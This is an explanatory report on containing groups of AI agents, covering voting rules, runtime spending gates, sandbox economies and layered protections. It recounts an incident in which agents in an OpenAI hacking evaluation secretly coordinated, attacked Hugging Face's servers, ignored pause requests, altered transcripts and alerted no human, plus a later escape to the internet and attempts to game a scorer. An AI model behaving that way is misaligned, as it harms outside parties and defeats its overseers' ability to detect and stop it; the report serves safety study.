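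Voting doesn't protect anyone who lacks a vote. Sellers' agents have no reason to ban a price agreement that benefits all of them, and teams with no agent present in the favour experiment could not object. Voting may not protect a minority of members either. In Chen's games with GPT-5.1, the rule that let agents vote someone out led to the highest elimination rate of the five rules, at 76% of agents.

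Giving one agent all the power isn't a good substitute. In Rehm's test with too little fish, the agent that could pass laws alone enacted every expulsion it proposed, yet only 15% of groups avoided starvation. That agent belonged to the group and its own survival was at stake, so the result doesn't show how an independent authority would do.

An outside authority can represent customers and other third parties, but it may know less about the work and can choose penalties badly. Operators can combine the two approaches by letting agents settle questions that affect only themselves, such as how to divide a quota, while someone outside the group sets its size and forbids harm to others. Both sets of rules still need enforcement that the agents can't switch off or vote away.

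## What can sandboxes and containment do, and where do they fail?

Sandboxes limit the damage agents can do but have much less effect on what they try to do. They also protect outsiders only while the boundary holds. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on another company.

### Four kinds of boundary

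People use the word "sandbox" for several boundaries that limit different harms.

| Boundary | Example | Harm it limits | Harm it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around a simulation | The towns in Emergence World | Damage to the outside world | Whatever agents do to each other inside |
| Around one agent's actions | A spending limit built into payment software | Specific acts, such as overspending | Harmful acts that meet the conditions |
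| Between agents | Separate computers with no shared channel | Collusion, spreading bad ideas, pooling discoveries | Mistakes that identical agents make separately |
| Between an agent economy and the human one | A market whose currency nobody can exchange for money | Losses that spread to people's savings and jobs | Unfair or unstable trading among the agents |

Each boundary can let more through in one direction than the other. In Emergence World, the agents' fires and thefts stayed inside the simulation, but real weather, news and web pages came in. Akkil and colleagues therefore say that their platform, unlike the earlier simulated worlds Smallville and Project Sid, is not a sandbox. How much harm agents can do to others depends on what gets out. Letting outside information in makes a test more realistic, but it also makes the run harder to repeat and can bring in an attacker's instructions.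 Operators can switch off the live information when they need identical conditions for two runs.

### How a runtime gate works

A runtime gate checks facts that software can verify and ignores the agent's reasons. Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent spend $1,000 a day. The gate allows a payment only if the recipient is on an approved list and the amount does not exceed the day's remaining budget.

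| Request | What the gate finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $600 to an approved supplier | Approved, and $1,000 remains | Paid, leaving $400 |
| $600 to the same supplier, with a note that the manager has agreed | Approved, but only $400 remains | Blocked |
| $300 to a new supplier | Not on the list | Blocked |
| $400 to an approved supplier for goods nobody needs | Approved, and $400 remains | Paid, leaving $0 |

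The agent's claim about the manager makes no difference, whether it is a lie, a mistake or the truth. The last payment goes through because the gate does not check whether the goods are useful.

Groups of agents make gates harder to design. If ten agents each have a $1,000 limit, together they can spend $10,000. A shared $1,000 limit solves this, but only if the gate checks the balance and deducts the payment in a single step. Otherwise, two agents can each request $600 at the same moment, and the gate will approve both because it checks each request against the full $1,000.

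Emergence World's gate on voting checks where an agent is. Some other gates check for consent, so an agent can't use certain social tools unless its partner has agreed.

Akkil and colleagues use three theoretical results to argue for gates over instructions. The first is a proof that if a model has any chance of producing a behaviour, some prompt of limited length can bring it out. The second is an argument that no general procedure can decide whether a text has a forbidden meaning, and the third is a proof that filtering harmful prompts is computationally intractable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They conclude that training and filters make attacks harder but can't guarantee safety by themselves.

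These results concern what a determined attacker could achieve, so they don't show that instructions usually fail. They also count against gates that must judge meaning, such as whether an email is misleading, but not against gates that only check facts, such as an agent's location or bank balance. Sometimes a designer can turn a question of meaning into a question of fact. All the confirmed deceptions in the Claude town were false claims to have run out of credits, so the software could have shown each agent's real balance next to its plea.

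The towns also don't measure how well gates prevent harm, because the designers put gates on voting but left theft and arson possible. All 683 crimes in the Gemini town were actions that the software allowed. A gate on arson would have meant fewer fires there, but nobody has tested whether the agents would have done other harm instead.

Some gates wait for a person's approval, which takes many staff when there are many agents. If 1,000 agents each need 100 approvals a day and each approval takes a minute, the company needs about 208 people working eight-hour days. Akkil and colleagues object that continuous human oversight slows the system to human speed and removes the autonomy that made it useful. Operators therefore have to reserve human approval for rare actions that are hard to reverse.

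### Sandboxes for whole economies

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, extend the idea of a sandbox to markets in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They call a set of agents that trade with each other a "sandbox economy" and classify such economies by whether someone designed them and how permeable they are.

| | Little passes to the human economy | Much passes to the human economy |
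|---|---|---|
| **Someone designed it** | A test market with play money | A marketplace where approved agents can buy real goods up to a limit |
| **It arose by itself** | Agents in a closed simulation start trading favours | Many owners' agents start buying from each other over the internet |

Tomašev and colleagues expect the default to be the bottom-right cell, a vast, highly permeable economy that nobody planned. Agents are most useful when their actions have real effects, such as booking an actual flight, so owners have good reason to connect them to ordinary shops and banks. But the same connections let losses spread from the agent economy to the human one. They compare the danger to high-frequency trading, in which automated systems can move prices faster than people can react. They also expect more capable agents to win better deals, which could increase their owners' existing advantages.

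One proposed mechanism is an auction, inspired by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in which each person's agent starts with the same amount of virtual currency. The aim is for nobody to prefer someone else's share to their own.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents compete for a morning slot on a computer. The loser gets the evening slot free. The morning slot is worth 80 credits more than the evening slot to Ana and 50 more to Ben, and Ana's agent wins it for 60.

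| | Value of Ana's result (morning slot and 40 credits) | Value of Ben's result (evening slot and 100 credits) |
|---|---|---|
| To Ana | 80 + 40 = 120 | 100 |
| To Ben | 50 + 40 = 90 | 100 |

Each prefers their own result, and Ben has more credits left for the next auction. A price would also discourage needless requests like those that overloaded the system in Anthropic's job-queue experiment.

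The auction's fairness depends on the boundary around it. If Ben can buy credits with dollars, the owners no longer start equal, and the richer one can win every slot. If Ana can register ten agents as ten different people, she gets 1,000 credits. Tomašev and colleagues therefore combine markets with identity checks, reputation records, and automated monitors that pass difficult cases to people. Even with equal credits, some agents may be better at bidding than others.

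They also propose "mission economies", in which markets reward agents for contributing to a shared goal, such as fighting a disease or improving sustainability. This would steer agents towards useful work as well as limit harm. But someone has to choose the mission and measure progress towards it, and agents may learn to raise the measured progress instead of improving the result.

### Several layers of protection

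*Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), by Tomašev and several of the same colleagues, applies these ideas to a different danger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system with abilities as broad as a person's, but they argue that such abilities may first appear in a group of agents. For example, one agent might find company accounts, another extract the figures and a third run the calculations, producing a financial analysis that none could have produced alone. Testing each agent separately would miss this "patchwork AGI".

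The proposed protection has four layers.

| Layer | Examples |
|---|---|
| Market design | Controlled exits from the sandbox, charges for harming others, automatic halts when activity surges |
| Safety of each agent | Resistance to manipulation, and the ability of people to interrupt it |
| Monitoring and oversight | Logs that auditors can check, and a watch for new abilities across the whole network |
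| Regulation | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power |

As with reviewers who share a blind spot, extra layers add little if they all miss the same attacks.

The most practical objection is that logging, checking and insuring every transaction takes money and time, which puts owners at a disadvantage if their competitors skip these steps. A voluntary sandbox may therefore attract careful owners and leave out the agents that most need containing. Banks and online shops could reduce this problem by dealing only with agents that have valid credentials, because agents eventually have to go through the human economy to get real money or goods.

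Both papers describe designs rather than working economies, and agents already deal with each other outside any such design. It is also unclear who should issue the identities, set each agent's starting credits and decide when to halt trading. A company that did all this would have great power over its competitors, and open environments have no authority that could do it.

### What formed among OpenAI's agents

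The Hugging Face incident tested three boundaries: those around agents' actions, between agents, and around the test as a whole. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began an evaluation of hacking ability called ExploitGym, running tens of thousands of agents on several models. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

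One agent with an impossible task left a message asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the message board and posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents soon had an organisation that nobody at OpenAI had given them:

- **A coordinator** gave hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed parts of their work on to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator.
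- **Specialists** looked for security flaws, searched for login details or concentrated on communication.
- **Recruiters** found agents that were near the end of their runs and urged them to try risky experiments for the good of the group.
- **Shared rules** told agents when to hold, stop or defer to whoever owned a piece of work, and let agents veto a proposal.

As Freeman would have expected, the group did not stay structureless. Resources also helped decide who led. The agent that started the board was running out of computing budget and handed its work to a successor with more left, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. The successor, which had been given the same task, became the coordinator.

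The group wasn't always well organised. Agents ignored requests to pause, blocked each other's work and sometimes fell into open conflict. Still, the group reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it had run for a very long time. This supports the claim in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a group can have abilities its members lack.

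The attack harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation. The agents ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports. They also gained access to parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

### A shared obstacle and training to collaborate

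According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones its models had never answered correctly before the incident. Only 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) were in that group. The agents most involved also had unusually large reasoning budgets, so they could keep trying long after they were stuck.

Most of them attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than to find answers. They could already produce answers but expected the scorer to reject them. The scorer didn't make the check they expected, so the attack didn't help them even with their own goal.

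Training may explain why agents contacted each other. OpenAI trains some models to delegate work to other agents and communicate with them, and it believes this habit carried over to settings where agents were supposed to work alone. Unauthorised communication became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the main model in the incident. In some training tasks, models also received rewards after getting round the limits of their environment, which would have made them more likely to try again.

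This explanation isn't settled. Anderson notes that agents made by Anthropic have also coordinated without permission, so it matters whether the two companies used similar training. A habit learned from being trained as a subordinate should be easier to remove than a general strategy learned because cooperation helps models succeed.

Once an agent found the board, its peers influenced it. One agent recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong, and it paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main attack quickly joined in.

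A few agents left the board after calling the hacking unethical, and others vetoed a plan to email a real person. Anderson saw no evidence that any agent had tried to stop the swarm, but OpenAI reports that some took destructive steps to prevent a transfer of private data. Even so, none of the 1,200 agents alerted a human, and only a handful considered it.

The fault-line argument fits only part of this. The agents formed a structure that nobody had assigned, which followed differences in resources and harmed outsiders. But a shared obstacle led agents with different tasks, running on at least two different models, to cooperate instead of splitting into rival camps.

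### Why a breach between agents weakens the outer boundary

Agents that can share discoveries are harder to contain than the same number working alone. As an invented example, suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. If the agents can't communicate, one gets out on average. If the first to succeed can tell all the others how, about 632 get out on average. With 10,000 agents, at least one is almost certain to escape. A boundary between agents therefore also protects the outside world, and a sandbox that holds against one agent may not hold against thousands.

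A shared board can also weaken agents' doubts about breaking a rule. An agent working alone has to decide by itself, but on a shared board the most willing agent can go first and the rest can cite its example.

### Why the incident gives no base rate

The incident doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would do this, because OpenAI had reduced several safeguards for the evaluation. The models refused fewer hacking requests than public versions do. The agents also ran without the instructions and surrounding software that customers' agents have, and without monitoring of their written reasoning.

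OpenAI later measured how often models broke into infrastructure during similar tests. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the models had ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though staff would still have had to act on the alert. The company produced both findings itself, after it knew what to look for.

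The agents on the board were also unusual. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part, and those that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% that joined the attack were therefore 90% of a largely self-selected group. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that OpenAI hasn't published the prompt it gave the agents. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the agents broke an explicit rule or only did something no one had thought to forbid.

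The outside investigation also had limits. It lasted six working days and concentrated on one week of activity. The investigators relied on AI agents to read much of the material, and these agents sometimes made confident mistakes. The records weren't completely reliable, since agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated.

### The owner could stop the agents but didn't know it should

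OpenAI ran every agent involved, so it had authority that nobody has in an open network. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board during training. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged similar activity, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, repairs to an overloaded system happened to erase the board, but the people in charge of the response didn't know how significant it was. The agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July.

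OpenAI's security monitoring next raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. A day later, the company realised that its own agents were responsible. The power to shut agents down was of little use during that time because the people who had it didn't know they needed to use it.

OpenAI wasn't the only developer with this kind of problem. Anderson describes a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 attempted a real attack on an open-source project by pressuring its maintainer, and copies of the model coordinated across separate runs.

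### What OpenAI changed

In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold. It also began to require monitoring of sufficiently capable models' written reasoning in training and evaluations where they use tools. When a severe alert arrives, staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

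On 20 September, soon after the new safeguards were introduced, a research model gained limited internet access from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a question. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

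During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it. The proposal is modelled on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls the proposal an aspiration, partly because each new level of ability can bring behaviour nobody predicted.

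In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described a training environment without internet access. The company also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models still found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to find these weaknesses in a test than in an incident, but the tests may have missed others.

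OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the changes. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its monitors automatically stop the work if a model gets online. A central system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and frontier models' output also stops if that system becomes unavailable. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI does not claim its sandboxes are impossible to breach.

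Cutting shutdown time from two and a half hours to thirty-five seconds is a great improvement, but that time is measured from when a person or an automated system gives the order. Faster shutdown would have helped in September, but in July it took days to notice the problem, and better detection and clearer rules about who must respond would have helped more.

On 18 November, EconoTimes reported that California had sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents allegedly escaped testing environments, and was asking a court to order safeguards. Until then, the company had largely decided for itself how strong its sandboxes should be, although people outside it bore some of the risk.

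### What containment gives up

A perfectly sealed sandbox would be safe for outsiders but of limited use. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes how OpenAI relies less on isolation as a model gets closer to real work.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | The internet, internal chats and the company's source code | The model's own dispositions, automatic filters and monitoring |
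| Public release | Customers' tasks and tools | The model's own dispositions, automatic filters and later investigation |

OpenAI calls moving a model from research to staff use a major change in risk. It accepts that risk because a model needs access to the company's code to help write it. Containment therefore allows time to examine a model, but other protections have to be ready by the time it is loosened.

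Separating agents can also prevent useful collaboration. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, and Anthropic's swarm for finding security flaws worked through a shared forum. Blocking all contact between agents would have stopped the conspiracy on OpenAI's message board, but it would also rule out this kind of work. An operator can keep some of the benefit by providing a monitored official channel open only to agents with the same task.

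Realistic testing is hard to reconcile with containment. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers reduce its refusals and give it difficult problems and plenty of time. Containment matters most under these conditions. Opening the sandbox to the real internet would make the test more realistic, but would expose people who never agreed to take part. A copy of the internet avoids this, but it is less complete and gets out of date, and an agent that notices the difference may behave differently. Operators therefore need to check the results of a sealed test again when a model first gets real access, which should start with a few permissions they can withdraw.

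### Can a boundary steer behaviour?

A boundary by itself mostly limits damage. When staff unknowingly erased the message board the OpenAI agents were using to cheat, the agents built another one. A blocked agent with a goal and a large budget has a reason to look for another route, which may be why impossible tasks caused so much trouble. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

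Boundaries steer agents better when they leave an acceptable way forward. In the experiment with confidential files, agents that a good gate had blocked usually still finished the task, because they could ask for approval or turn to a colleague. ExploitGym's impossible tasks offered no such alternative. OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting a broken or impossible task, asking for clarification or stopping.

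Containment can also affect what models learn. If a model earns a reward by exploiting a gap in its training environment, training strengthens the habit of looking for gaps. Closing the gap prevents this, as does a monitor that catches the attempt and withholds the reward. A strong sandbox during training may therefore influence how a model behaves after it leaves the sandbox. However, withholding rewards only from the attempts that a monitor catches could teach a model to hide them better.
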